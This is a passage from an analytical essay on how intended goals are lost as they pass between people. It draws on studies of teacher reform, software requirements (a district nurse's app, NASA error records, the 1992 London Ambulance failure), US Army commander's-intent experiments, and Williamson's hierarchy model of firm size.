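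On balance, misunderstanding explains Mrs. Oublier's teaching far better than refusal does, and it is the more likely explanation for many of the eleven Michigan teachers whose lessons stayed procedural. The Michigan study cannot show what share of failures across the state came from each cause. A direct test would show teachers recordings of two lessons, one about ideas and one about procedures, and ask which better fits the standards. Teachers who chose correctly but still taught procedurally would be refusing the goal, not misunderstanding it. The answer also matters for HCH, whose members would all share one person's values and so have little reason to refuse.

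### What the better-informed districts had

Policymakers in the three districts that pursued the harder aims understood the standards more deeply than policymakers elsewhere. Edlefson reports that their formal rank made no difference. According to Spillane, what mattered was knowledge of the subject and long, intensive thought and discussion about the new ideas.

Local leaders could influence both. In these districts, they knew which teachers were strong in mathematics or keen to change, and brought them in to help interpret the standards. They also drew on universities and professional associations, and administrators and teachers trusted one another enough to discuss teaching. Officials in the other districts spent their time meeting the state's procedural requirements. Money helped, but at least one of the less wealthy districts still found ways to make the time.

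The pattern was similar among teachers. Three of the four who had changed their teaching extensively worked in the same district, which Spillane calls Riverville. They had 9 to 18 years of experience and had taught traditionally until four or five years earlier. Two of them said they were not especially interested in mathematics. They read the national standards together, watched videotapes of other people trying to teach that way, ran a study group, and talked about their lessons at recess and lunch. The fourth, Ms. Yarrow, had learned many of the reformers' ideas as a student, from university teachers who taught mathematics that way, and she kept looking for people outside her district to talk with.

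The eleven teachers whose teaching stayed procedural had also attended workshops, on subjects such as manipulatives and problem solving. But only three of them reported talking to colleagues for ideas about reforming their teaching, and they mostly wanted activities to use in class. Spillane observes that these teachers had no chance to test their understanding of a phrase like "problem solving" against anyone else's. A teacher who thinks it means story problems can collect story problems for years without finding a reason to doubt that. Six of the eleven worked in districts that had made extensive efforts to change the core of mathematics teaching, so district efforts were not enough without this kind of contact.

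However, discussion may have worked through peer pressure as well as better understanding. The Riverville teachers felt they owed it to one another to improve, and one described a colleague "dragging us along". A principal-agent theorist could fairly say that the study groups made it harder to shirk. The groups both taught the teachers and put pressure on them, and the Michigan evidence does not show how much each contributed.

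### Larger and later studies

A larger survey supports the importance of learning time, but also suggests that what teachers study matters. *State Policy and Classroom Performance* (Cohen and Hill, 1998) used a 1994 survey of 1,000 California elementary school teachers. About two-thirds had attended at least one of five kinds of mathematics workshop in the previous year, but roughly half of those who attended one spent a day or less on it. Teachers who had studied the new materials their pupils would use reported more of the teaching that the state wanted.

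However, the survey relied on teachers' descriptions of their own practice, and Mrs. Oublier would have described herself as a success. Pupils' test scores are less open to this problem. Cohen and Hill (2000), in *Instructional Policy and Classroom Performance*, compared the survey with state test scores and concluded that teachers' opportunities to learn also influenced achievement, at least indirectly. But keener teachers may have sought out the better workshops, and it is hard to rule that out with a single survey.

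A small study of American high school teachers suggests that much more training does not necessarily solve the problem. Walker (2019), in *Teacher Interpretations of the Goals of Mathematics Professional Development*, followed four volunteers through a programme that offered each up to 86 hours of training in a year. The programme had two broad goals, each with four objectives: to improve teachers' knowledge of how to teach algebra, and to improve pupils' algebra. When Walker asked the teachers to state the goals in their own words, their answers were consistent with the programme, but each teacher had settled on just one of its objectives.

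One of them, whom Walker calls Doug Collins, thought the programme's purpose was to raise scores in the end-of-course algebra exam. When Walker asked to see lessons that fitted its goals, Collins chose two that reviewed or extended material before a test. Better scores were one of the objectives, but he had picked out the part of the programme closest to what a school already expects of its teachers.

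Kathy Gibson, as Walker calls her, wanted more activities that would raise deeper questions. When he asked what the trainers had been trying to achieve, she said she didn't know. Yet her lessons were full of what the trainers had hoped for. In one, her pupils argued about how many times a circle and a parabola can cross, and defended their answers to the class. She didn't need to know the programme's purpose because her own aim happened to lead to the same kind of lesson.

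Some of the narrowing may have begun with the trainers. On the first day they summarised the goals as knowing more about algebra, teaching it and improving how to teach it. Their written proposal was much more detailed, so even 86 hours of training may not have included a full explanation of the programme's goals.

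## How use-cases are lost in software projects

Walker's trainers shortened their goals before any teacher heard them. Goals are routinely shortened in software projects too, because several people usually rewrite a request before it reaches a programmer. A user describes a need to a manager, an analyst turns the manager's request into a formal requirement, and a team leader splits the requirement into *tickets*, short entries in a task list that each give a programmer a few days' work. Each person writes for the next reader, and often nobody reads the result back to the user.

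### From a basement flat to a line of code

Suppose a district nurse visits a man who takes a strong painkiller. He cannot remember whether the morning nurse gave him one, so she wants to check the record on her tablet computer before giving him a dose. His basement flat has no mobile signal, like about one in ten of the homes she visits. Her need could reach a programmer as follows.

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
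|---|---|---|
| Request from the nurses' manager | "The nurses need to see medication records on their tablets." | The basement, the missing signal and the doubt about the last dose |
| Requirement | "Users shall be able to view a patient's medication record on a mobile device." | The nurse, and how often she needs the record |
| Ticket | "Add a medication tab to the app. Fetch today's entries from the server and list them, newest first." | The decision that she will base on the list |
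| Code | Ask the server for today's entries and list whatever comes back. | The difference between "no dose today" and "no connection" |

The new tab works in the office, where the connection is good. When the nurse opens it in the basement, where it is poor, the list is empty. The nurse concludes that nobody has given the man a painkiller today and gives him a second dose.

Everyone in this chain had a sensible reason for their wording. The manager was speaking for forty nurses, so left out the details of one visit. The analyst wrote "users" because doctors and pharmacists would open the record too. The team leader kept the ticket short so that a programmer could finish it that week. Each wording is a fair summary of the one before, and an auditor comparing any two neighbouring rows would probably approve the change.

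A written description can omit what should happen when the connection is lost, but the finished program will do something when it fails, whether or not anyone chose what. At this last stage, a programmer who may never have met a district nurse ends up answering the question that the manager dropped.

A programmer who knows only that connections sometimes fail can't tell what to build, because the right design depends on how often they fail. If the signal failed once a year, a clear error message would be enough, and the nurse could telephone the office. But it fails at one visit in ten, so the app should keep a copy of the day's records on the tablet.

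Many teams try to keep the user in mind by writing requirements as *user stories*, such as "As a nurse, I want to see today's medication so that I do not give a dose twice." This records who the user is and why she needs the list, and a good programmer might see from it that an empty list is dangerous. But the usual form has no place for where she will use the software, so the story will mention that the basement has no signal only if someone knows this and thinks it worth adding.

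### What developers knew about the field

A programmer who had worked in community nursing would probably have thought of the basement without being told. For *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (1988), Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed people on 17 large projects in nine companies and found that few programmers knew the field their software was for. According to Ralph Johnson, who summarised the study on a programmers' wiki under the same title, most of the systems were military, and building one usually took hundreds of people five years or more.

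The researchers traced lost productivity and quality to three problems: requirements changed and conflicted, communication broke down or had to pass through bottlenecks, and few people knew the *application domain* well. The application domain is the field that the software is for, such as air defence or telephone switching. One participant said that "writing code isn't the problem, understanding the problem is the problem". Designers who did not know the field often could not tell from a written requirement what the customer intended.

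They also found that designers needed accounts of how people would operate the system, and in what surroundings, but that these were "too seldom passed from the customer to the developer". In the nurse's case, such an account would have described a few visits, including a bad one. Without it, a designer has to imagine the visits, and a designer who does not know the field will imagine easy ones.

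Some people could imagine use-cases well. In many of the projects, one or two people, usually senior systems engineers, took charge of the design. In about a third of the projects, one of them had remarkable control over the outcome, and colleagues sometimes credited that person with saving the system. These designers stood out for how much they knew about the application. One person quoted in the study said that somebody had spent a hundred million dollars to put that knowledge in his head.

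These people did for a whole project what Naur's group A did for its compiler. This works as long as everyone else can reach them, so a single such person becomes a bottleneck on a project with hundreds of staff.

Customers cannot always supply the missing accounts. Martine Devos replied to Johnson on the wiki that users often do not know their own scenarios, or do not want to share them because they have informal ways round the official procedures. A nurse who writes doses on a scrap of paper and copies them into the record in the evening may not want to explain this to an analyst sent by her manager.

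The field study relies on what people remembered and chose to tell, and colleagues may credit a designer with saving a project partly because it ended well. The study also did not compare these projects with others whose staff all knew the field the software was for. Large military systems of the 1980s are an extreme case, because few programmers have done the work these systems support, such as commanding a ship. Some of the changing requirements that Curtis and his colleagues describe were probably changes of mind, not misunderstandings.

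### Errors on Voyager and Galileo

Error records depend less on memory than interviews do. Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, studied records of errors that engineers found on two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, during integration and system testing. At this late stage, engineers put the parts together and test the whole system. Lutz classed 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

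Lutz traced each error back in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human mistake that produced it, and then to the weakness in the team's process that made the mistake likely. In the nurse's app, the fault would be the empty list. The mistake would be that the programmer didn't know about the missing signal, and the weakness would be that nobody on the programming team ever spoke to a nurse.

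She sorted the faults into four types:

- **Behavioural faults:** the program does something, but not what the requirement calls for.
- **Operating faults:** the program omits a step it needs, often a check that incoming data are plausible.
- **Conditional faults:** the program acts on a wrong limit or condition.
- **Interface faults:** the program interacts wrongly with another part of the system.

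Behavioural faults made up 52 per cent of the safety-related errors on Voyager (about 45 errors) and 47 per cent on Galileo (about 57). Behavioural, operating and conditional faults all occurred mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement.

That description covers two different mistakes. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, no one had identified the requirement, so the developers could not have misread it. Lutz links these omissions to beliefs that are common among builders of control systems and often false, such as the belief that they can foresee the conditions in which the software will run. The other errors are closer to Wentworth's claim, because someone had stated the requirement and the developers still got it wrong.

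Interface faults, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. The developers lacked documents on how the hardware behaved, or did not hear about decisions that affected them. This is mostly a result of factoring. Lutz advised projects to "modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication", so that a team can own one part and still talk freely about the rest.

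Her comparison with less serious errors gives the figures a baseline. Safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while other errors came more often from the design phase. Wrong limits were especially dangerous, and a conditional fault had a 73 per cent chance of being safety-related.

The sample probably exaggerates the role of requirements in software errors generally, because programmers find many coding slips by running their own part of the program, and these never reach system testing. A programmer's wrong belief about the rest of the spacecraft can go unnoticed until someone connects the parts. Testing caught these errors before they could do harm in flight, so they are evidence of both how misunderstandings arise and how a careful project finds them.

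Later reviews of aerospace software found similar problems. In an article published by NASA (2013), engineers who had reviewed their spacecraft software reported that most of 130 root causes were an inadequate understanding of "the requirements and design of a function or interface", not coding errors. That category does not separate people who misunderstood what the software was for from people who misunderstood how it worked. In a 2023 review of 55 aerospace software failures, NASA attributed 40 per cent to missing code, in some cases because nobody had foreseen the situation.

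Some of these situations could not have been in anyone's instructions because nobody knew about them yet. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, point out that engineers keep discovering new requirements for a spacecraft's software after it is in use. Such use-cases differ from those that users know well but developers never hear about, although the program can fail in the same way.

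### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

Anyone could have asked London's ambulance crews how they worked, but in October 1992 the London Ambulance Service switched to a computer system that depended on them working differently. The *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (Page, Williams and Boyd, 1993) presents the findings of an inquiry commissioned by the health authority responsible for the service.

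The service covered about 600 square miles and took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Under the old method, a call-taker wrote the details on a paper form and looked up the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who removed duplicates and passed it to an allocator for that part of London. The allocator chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher telephoned its station or radioed the crew. The whole process was supposed to take no more than three minutes. It was laborious and relied on staff to remember that two callers had reported the same accident.

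Managers wanted a computer to do most of the dispatching. Location equipment would track each vehicle, and crews would report their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the cab, for instance when they reached the patient. The system would then find the nearest suitable ambulance and send it the order.

To choose well, the computer needed almost perfect information about where every vehicle was and whether it was free. The system relied on crews to press the right buttons in the right order, even when they had more urgent things to do, such as treating a patient in cardiac arrest. It also relied on them to drive their assigned vehicle, but they sometimes took another one, or a different crew answered the call. Finally, it relied on radio signals that did not get through in some parts of London, and on channels that became congested when many crews used them at once.

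Under the old method these habits did little harm. A dispatcher who telephoned a station needed an ambulance to leave, and it hardly mattered which one. If he lost track of a vehicle, he could radio the crew. Control room staff corrected small errors all day, and this work was easy to overlook because it went well.

The inquiry team described the written specification as highly precise about how the system should operate, and so prescriptive that it left suppliers little room for their own ideas. But the ambulance crews had played little part in writing it, although managers had invited union representatives to take part. It therefore specified what the computer should do with the information, but not how crews would provide it.

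The service put the whole system into operation on 26 October 1992. Over the day, the computer's record of the fleet became less accurate. The system sent two ambulances to some incidents and failed to choose the closest vehicle for others. Whenever something did not fit, it produced an exception message for staff to deal with. They could not keep up, the unanswered messages produced more messages, and the older ones scrolled off the screen. People who were still waiting rang again, which lengthened the queue and made the number of calls exceptional even though the number of emergencies was not. Crews grew frustrated, used the voice radio more and made more mistakes with the buttons, which made the computer's record even less accurate.

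On the afternoon of 27 October the staff went back to choosing ambulances themselves but still used the computer to take calls. The inquiry team wrote that on those two days, despite some unacceptably slow responses, "overall the system did what it had been designed to do". In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, the software largely met S, but K was false.

But lost use-cases were only one of the causes. Managers had insisted on a deadline of January 1992 that many potential suppliers thought too tight, and they hired a small software company that had never built an ambulance dispatch system. The software was incomplete and had 81 known, unresolved problems when the service began to rely on it. Many staff had forgotten their training because it had taken place so long before. On the day of the switch, managers also took away the paper records and rearranged the control room, which separated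 people who were used to solving problems together.

A second failure, on 4 November, was caused by a programming error unrelated to how crews worked. Early that morning the system slowed down and then stopped, and the staff returned to paper. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never released it, so the memory eventually ran out.

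It is also doubtful that managers simply did not know how the crews worked. The inquiry team found that senior managers believed installing the system would be enough to change working practices. Many staff found it too restrictive and kept using their own judgement within it. To the extent that managers knew about the vehicle swaps and meant to end them, their mistake was predicting that people would give up a habit when a computer required it, not losing a use-case.

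Even willing crews would have sent the computer a good deal of wrong information, because there were radio black spots and crews treating patients pressed buttons late. The designers had given the system few ways to handle these errors. Some crews may also have seen little reason to help the system work, because relations with managers were poor after a long national pay dispute in 1989 and 1990.

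The first two days of the disaster, and especially the demand for near-perfect information during them, therefore fit Wentworth's claim best. A quieter control room, better training and more time would probably have made those days less bad, but a design that needed every crew to report every step correctly would still have been unsafe.

### How common the problem is

The London disaster shows how much damage a lost use-case can contribute to, but one case cannot show how often projects lose them. The most widely quoted figures on failed software projects come from the Standish Group's *Chaos Report*, which attributes many failures to poor requirements and to leaving users out, but researchers who study requirements regard it as seriously flawed. Some of them set up an international series of surveys to replace conventional wisdom with better evidence.

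Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report the second round of their survey, which ran in 2014 and 2015. They invited companies in ten countries, and 228 completed the questionnaire, 74 of them in Brazil. Normally one person answered for each company. Respondents picked the five most critical problems in their own work from a list of 21. They also marked the ones that had been a major cause of failed projects.

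| Problem | Chose it among their five | Called it a major cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Moving targets | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract, open to several readings | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 |
| Communication flaws within the team | 62 (27%) | 25 |

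The 48 per cent is the share of respondents who put hidden requirements among their five worst problems, not the share of projects that had them. Respondents chose from a list that the researchers had drawn up in advance, which had no entry for lost use-cases. The nurse's basement could count as a hidden requirement, a communication flaw or a requirement open to several readings, and adding up the answers for all three would count some companies twice. "Moving targets" includes goals that really changed.

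*Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (Mafra, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2016) uses the same answers to compare companies that plan a whole project at the start with companies that use *agile* methods, which means working in short rounds and adjusting as they go. It also divides the companies by size, making six groups in all. Incomplete or hidden requirements were among the top problems in every group. This is some evidence that neither style of management removes the difficulty, though one group had only four companies and the comparison left out companies that mixed the two styles.

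Respondents also explained in their own words what caused their problems. Méndez Fernández and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the Austrian and Brazilian answers. It found that the most common explanations for hidden requirements were unqualified or inexperienced staff, missing domain knowledge, unclear business needs and poorly defined requirements, although the last of these nearly restates the problem.

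Only a few respondents gave each of the more specific explanations. For large agile companies, Mafra and colleagues list 13 causes of incomplete or hidden requirements. Two respondents mentioned unclear roles on the customer's side, and only one mentioned each of the other causes. For moving targets, three respondents blamed changing business needs and two wrote that the customer did not know what he wanted. Customers might have given different explanations. When asked how they dealt with poor communication, respondents most often mentioned greater commitment from the customer and early feedback.

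All these answers are practitioners' opinions about their own projects. They are useful because few other people are in a position to know, but respondents can only report misunderstandings that somebody noticed. If a team built the wrong thing and its customer quietly stopped using it, the team may remember the project as a success. The survey is also about a decade old, so its percentages describe the industry at that time.

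*Requirements Are Slipping Through the Gaps* (Elizabeth Bjarnason, Krzysztof Wnuk and Björn Regnell, 2011) examines how requirements get lost inside one large company. It draws on interviews with nine practitioners at the company, which developed software for a market rather than a single customer. Such a company has nobody who can settle what was meant, because the people who will use the product have not bought it yet.

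Bjarnason and her colleagues found four factors that affected how well people communicated requirements: the scale of the work, the passage of time, whether people shared a common view, and how the company made decisions. Interviewees linked communication gaps to disappointed customers, poor quality and wasted effort. The researchers began with their own assumptions about causes and effects, and they interviewed only nine people at one company, so the study cannot show how widespread the pattern is. It is more useful for showing that a requirement can disappear gradually as it passes between people over time, without anyone explaining it badly.

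The larger survey's list of 21 problems included "Weak knowledge of customer's application domain", which Curtis and his colleagues had thought one of the three that mattered most. Yet it was not a top problem in any of the six groups, and it is hard to tell why. Developers may know their customers' fields better than they did in 1988, and most commercial software is easier to understand than a weapons system. But a programmer who has never heard of basement flats without a signal does not know that he lacks this knowledge. When he finds out later, he is more likely to see the problem as a requirement that somebody failed to mention.

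## Whether stating the purpose is enough: a test in the US Army

A user story gives the reason for a request in one clause. Many armies go further and expect every order to explain what the commander is trying to achieve, as well as what each unit must do. This purpose, called the commander's *intent*, is meant to guide soldiers when the order no longer fits the situation. If stating a goal were enough to pass it on, armies that teach their officers to write intent statements should rarely see a subordinate pursue the wrong goal.

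### Why armies state intent as well as tasks

Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until noon. If the enemy starts crossing at a ford two miles upstream, he can follow his orders and still achieve nothing. But if he knows that he is there to keep the enemy on the far bank while the rest of the battalion withdraws, he can send soldiers to the ford. If the enemy had come to the bridge as planned, he could have done his job without knowing its purpose.

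The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* also argues that one large change in the situation can put tasks and plans out of date, while the intent stays comparatively constant. Ryan, a US Army major, explains in the 1997 study *Initiative and Intent* that this came to matter more from Napoleon's time onwards, because battles grew too large and complex for one commander to control directly and junior officers had to make more decisions without orders.

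The best-known version of the practice is the German *Auftragstaktik*, usually translated as mission command, which grew out of the Prussian army's response to Napoleon. Admirers describe it as more a habit of the whole army than a procedure. Superiors gave up some control. In return, they expected subordinates to act unprompted, and backed them when they did so in good faith. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, wrote that subordinate headquarters had to know the purpose of an order so that they could still pursue it when conditions forced them to depart from the order. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) retells a story about a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following his superior's direction. The major told Prince Frederick Charles that he had been trained to treat such an order as if it came from the king. The prince replied that the king had made him a major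 because he expected him to know when not to obey.

Patterson's *Commander's Intent* (1995) traces the idea in the US Army to the Field Service Regulations of 1905, which drew on German models, though many American officers think the army adopted it in 1982. From the start, there was no settled view of how far down the ranks the information should go. Eben Swift, the officer who did most to bring the practice to America, wrote in 1906 that only the commander's staff needed to know his future intentions. By 1993 the army's main manual required soldiers two levels below the commander to understand his intent.

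### Four battalions and two surprises

Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested how well this worked. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) describes his exercise with four active-duty battalions (two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry). A battalion has several hundred soldiers, divided into companies. Four company commanders from each battalion took part.

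Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of his intent. His company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, and they briefed these back to him. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

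A researcher read both sets of orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something blocked the companies from completing their own missions, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's overall aim. In the second, they completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the commander's intent statement contained enough information to guide the companies in both situations.

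The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video as they worked out their answers (Shattuck and Woods, 2000, *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*). The battalion commander then watched the recordings and compared the answers with his own.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, for a total of 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these (53 per cent) matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander chose to stay where he was because he had misread the information, and staying happened to be what his superior wanted. In another three, the company commander's decision differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves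 11 matching responses, or 34 per cent of the 32.

These officers had a written statement of purpose, a full set of orders, a week to study them and a chance to brief their plans back. Few managers explain a task so thoroughly. But all 32 responses came from situations that the researchers had designed to make the plan unworkable, so the 34 per cent figure does not measure how often company commanders misunderstand an order that still suits the situation.

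### What went wrong

The company commanders whose answers matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and to the intent statement, and recognised that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those whose answers did not match generally did not mention the intent statement. Ignoring the statement may have caused the failures, or officers who had never understood it may have found little in it to use.

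Some would not leave their assigned mission even when a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the purpose of the whole operation. Others did not take into account information they had received about enemy units, and a few put off deciding until they had more information. One wanted to reposition his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit its flank as it moved. He may have understood the intent but lacked the tactical knowledge to act on it.

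In some cases, the two commanders used the same term differently. Shattuck gives the example of "delay", the army's term for a particular kind of operation. One officer might take it to mean stopping the enemy at a line until a set hour, and another to mean giving ground slowly. Neither would think to ask, because each thinks they know what the word means. A civilian might ask, because they wouldn't know the technical term.

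Only some of these failures concern the goal itself. The officers who stuck to their missions while the larger purpose was in danger come closest to what Wentworth described. But they may have understood the purpose and thought they had no authority to depart from their orders. Ryan lists such authority as a condition for initiative, along with willingness, ability and useful information. Shattuck does not report how many responses failed for each reason, so his study cannot show what share of the failures were misunderstandings.

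The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and the data did not suggest that those who had served longer did better. With only 16 officers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result casts some doubt on Shattuck's own remedy, which he calls imparting presence. He wants commanders to explain how they reach decisions and to spend more time with their subordinates, so that the subordinates learn to think as they do. The superiors in his study may not have explained their reasoning, but the study offers no evidence that doing so would have helped.

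### Intent statements without much intent

The difficulty may lie partly in what commanders write. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. He and his colleagues also examined 35 statements from field exercises at the US Army's National Training Center and sorted their contents into seven categories. According to Stewart, 34 of the 35 described the desired outcome, but only eight mentioned the higher-level goals that the mission served. More than a third of the content described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the orders.

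Klein suggested that the exercise may have caused the gap, because no higher headquarters was taking part and commanders had little larger purpose to report. But Shattuck's battalions also filled intent statements with plans, and Shattuck and Woods found that the statements were often very specific about method. They compare such a statement to a single path through a maze, which helps until something unexpected blocks it. The subordinate then needs to know where the exit is and which other routes are acceptable.

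One brigade commander at the training centre was proud of his clear intent statements. He began one by saying that the brigade had to protect the corps and the build-up of forces behind it. But most of the rest told each unit which hill to secure, which enemy force to destroy and which approach to block. On the face of it, a subordinate who could not do his part as described had already failed to achieve the intent.

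At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify the battalion's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander pointed to one task and said that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thinks this was arguably clearer than the written statement of intent. The battalion commander now knew what depended on him, so if the task became impossible, he could look for another way to let the task force through.

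The brigade commander also had an advantage when he spoke, because the question he was answering showed him what his listener did not understand. When he wrote the earlier statement, he had to guess what several units would need to know in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Naur's group A had the same advantage when it corrected group B's proposals. The commander's spoken and written statements are only loosely comparable, though, because they came from different stages of the exercise.

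### How strict should the standard be?

Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, objects to the way Shattuck scored the answers. He says that in some armies a statement of intent guides subordinates towards the solution the commander has in mind, while in others it sets limits within which they may choose any solution. He associates the first approach with the US Army and the second with the British and Canadian armies, though he says the evidence for this contrast is inconclusive.

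Shattuck asked battalion commanders whether a captain's answer matched their own. A captain could therefore propose something different that served the purpose equally well and still count as a failure. The three answers that commanders accepted as "along the right lines" may have been like this. Counting them as matches gives 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 rejected answers may also have fallen within the commanders' intent, but nobody asked the commanders whether they did.

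This objection probably does not apply to most of the rejected answers. Shattuck describes officers who ignored known enemy units, began a move they had no time to finish, or let the larger operation fail in order to protect their own task. Those answers are poor even if the commander's solution was only one of several good ones. But he does not say how many there were, so the share of answers that served the purpose is unknown.

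Commanders may also have good reason to want a close match. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave brigades a target, a direction of advance and a deadline, and left the rest to them. At one point, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. All three brigades could have known the campaign's purpose and still failed to help one another, because people can know a purpose without knowing what their neighbours will do about it.

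Using the battalion commander's answer as the standard raises another problem, because that answer may have been a new decision rather than something already contained in his intent. He wrote his intent before he saw either situation report, and said what he expected only after seeing them. Nobody tested whether he would have given the same answer a month later, or whether another battalion commander would have drawn the same conclusion from his written statement. Shattuck had former battalion commanders watch the recordings as neutral observers, but he does not report any scores from them.

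The sample was also small. Even if the 32 responses had been independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent. The responses were not independent, because each officer gave two and each battalion commander judged eight.

More importantly, the study had no comparison group of company commanders who received the same orders without an intent statement, so nobody knows how many of those would have matched. If the figure had been 10 per cent, stating the purpose would have more than tripled the rate. The study is therefore good evidence that a written purpose can fail to guide capable people who have studied it, but it does not show that writing one is useless.

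### Later attempts to measure and train the skill

Later researchers looked for measures that depend less on a single right answer. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people rank possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task. A ranking can show that a subordinate shares most of the leader's priorities even if the two disagree about the best option.

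*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) used true-or-false statements in a joint exercise between the United States and Singapore. This method can distinguish people who accept false statements from people who reject true ones. But it mainly tests what participants know about the situation, and a captain may know where the enemy is without knowing what his commander would want him to do.

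Shattuck proposed turning his experiment into training. A unit would film its commander and subordinates responding separately to the same surprises. They would then watch the recordings together and discuss where their reasoning differed. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a similar but simpler exercise with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. A leader described a situation and asked a series of "what if" questions. The others said what they would do and why, and the leader explained how far their answers fitted his intent.

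In a sample scenario, a soldier reports seeing a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar. The leader's stated intent is "Mission first. People always." That motto does not settle whether anyone should tell the husband, who is deployed with the unit. To answer follow-up questions, such as what to do if the husband is about to go on leave, the leader has to say what he thinks the motto requires.

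After discussions of 45 to 75 minutes, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leaders' more closely than before, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent. However, the study had no control group, and some teams were random groups of captains on a course, with one of them acting as commander. People who barely know each other may learn a good deal from any hour of conversation. The researchers also measured the effect straight after the session, and did not test whether the soldiers would make better decisions weeks later, when a plan had failed and they could not reach their commander.

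## How errors grow through layers of management

Shattuck's figure of 34 per cent is for one handover, from a battalion commander to his captains. In a real campaign, the order would first have passed through a division and a brigade, and each captain would then have had to explain it to his platoon leaders. Large companies and government departments pass instructions through at least as many levels, as do some systems of AI agents.

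In the simplest model of such a chain, each handover preserves a fraction *a* of what the person above intended, so *k* handovers preserve *a*ᵏ. With *a* = 0.9, four handovers preserve 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 of the original intent, so about a third is lost even though each person kept nine-tenths of what they received. After seven handovers, less than half is left.

### Williamson's limit on the size of a firm

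Economists used this multiplication to explain why firms do not grow for ever. Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, started from the fact that one manager can supervise only so many people. A firm that wants more workers must therefore add levels of management, and each new level puts another handover between the head of the firm and the work. His model has these variables:

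- *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, somewhere between 0 and 1.
- *s* is the span of control, the number of subordinates under each manager.
- *n* is the number of levels, from the head of the firm down to the production workers.
- *w*₀ is a production worker's wage, and β is the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below.
- *P* is the price of a unit of output, and *r* is what the unit costs apart from wages.

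A firm with *n* levels has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ production workers. Only a fraction *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of their work serves the goals of the person at the top, so useful output is (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹. Each new level multiplies the workforce by *s* but useful output only by *as*, which is smaller. The wage bill therefore eventually catches up with revenue.

Suppose each manager has ten subordinates, people at each level earn one and a half times as much as those one level below, and a production worker whose effort is fully on target produces goods worth twice a production worker's wage after other costs. The results below use *a* = 0.9 and are in units of one production worker's wage.

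| Levels | Production workers | Intent preserved | Revenue after other costs | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | 13,122 | 11,764 | 1,358 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | 118,098 | 117,646 | 452 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 1,062,882 | 1,176,469 | −113,587 |

This firm does best with five levels. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the general solution. With the price taken after other costs, it is

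*n*\* = 1 + [log(*w*₀ / (*P* − *r*)) + log(*s* / (*s* − β)) + log(log *s* / log *as*)] / log *a*

For the firm in the table this comes to 5.6, between the two most profitable sizes. As *a* approaches 1, the best size grows without limit.

The answer is extremely sensitive to *a*. If each handover in the same firm preserved 95 per cent instead of 90, profit would peak at eleven levels and ten billion production workers, which is more people than are alive, rather than at the size of a medium-sized manufacturer. The model leaves out other things that would stop the firm long before that, such as the fall in price as it flooded its market. But because *a* is also very hard to measure, the model is more useful for showing that a limit could exist than for locating it.

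Williamson also let *a* depend on the span, since a manager with fewer subordinates can spend longer with each. In one version, *a* = exp(−*ks*²), where *k* is a constant. If a span of ten preserves 90 per cent of the intent at each handover, a span of five preserves 97.4 per cent. With the narrower span, a firm of 10,000 workers needs six handovers instead of four and about 2,500 managers instead of 1,111, but it keeps 85 per cent of the intent instead of 66. Williamson concluded that larger firms would have more levels and narrower spans, though Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the formula Williamson chose.

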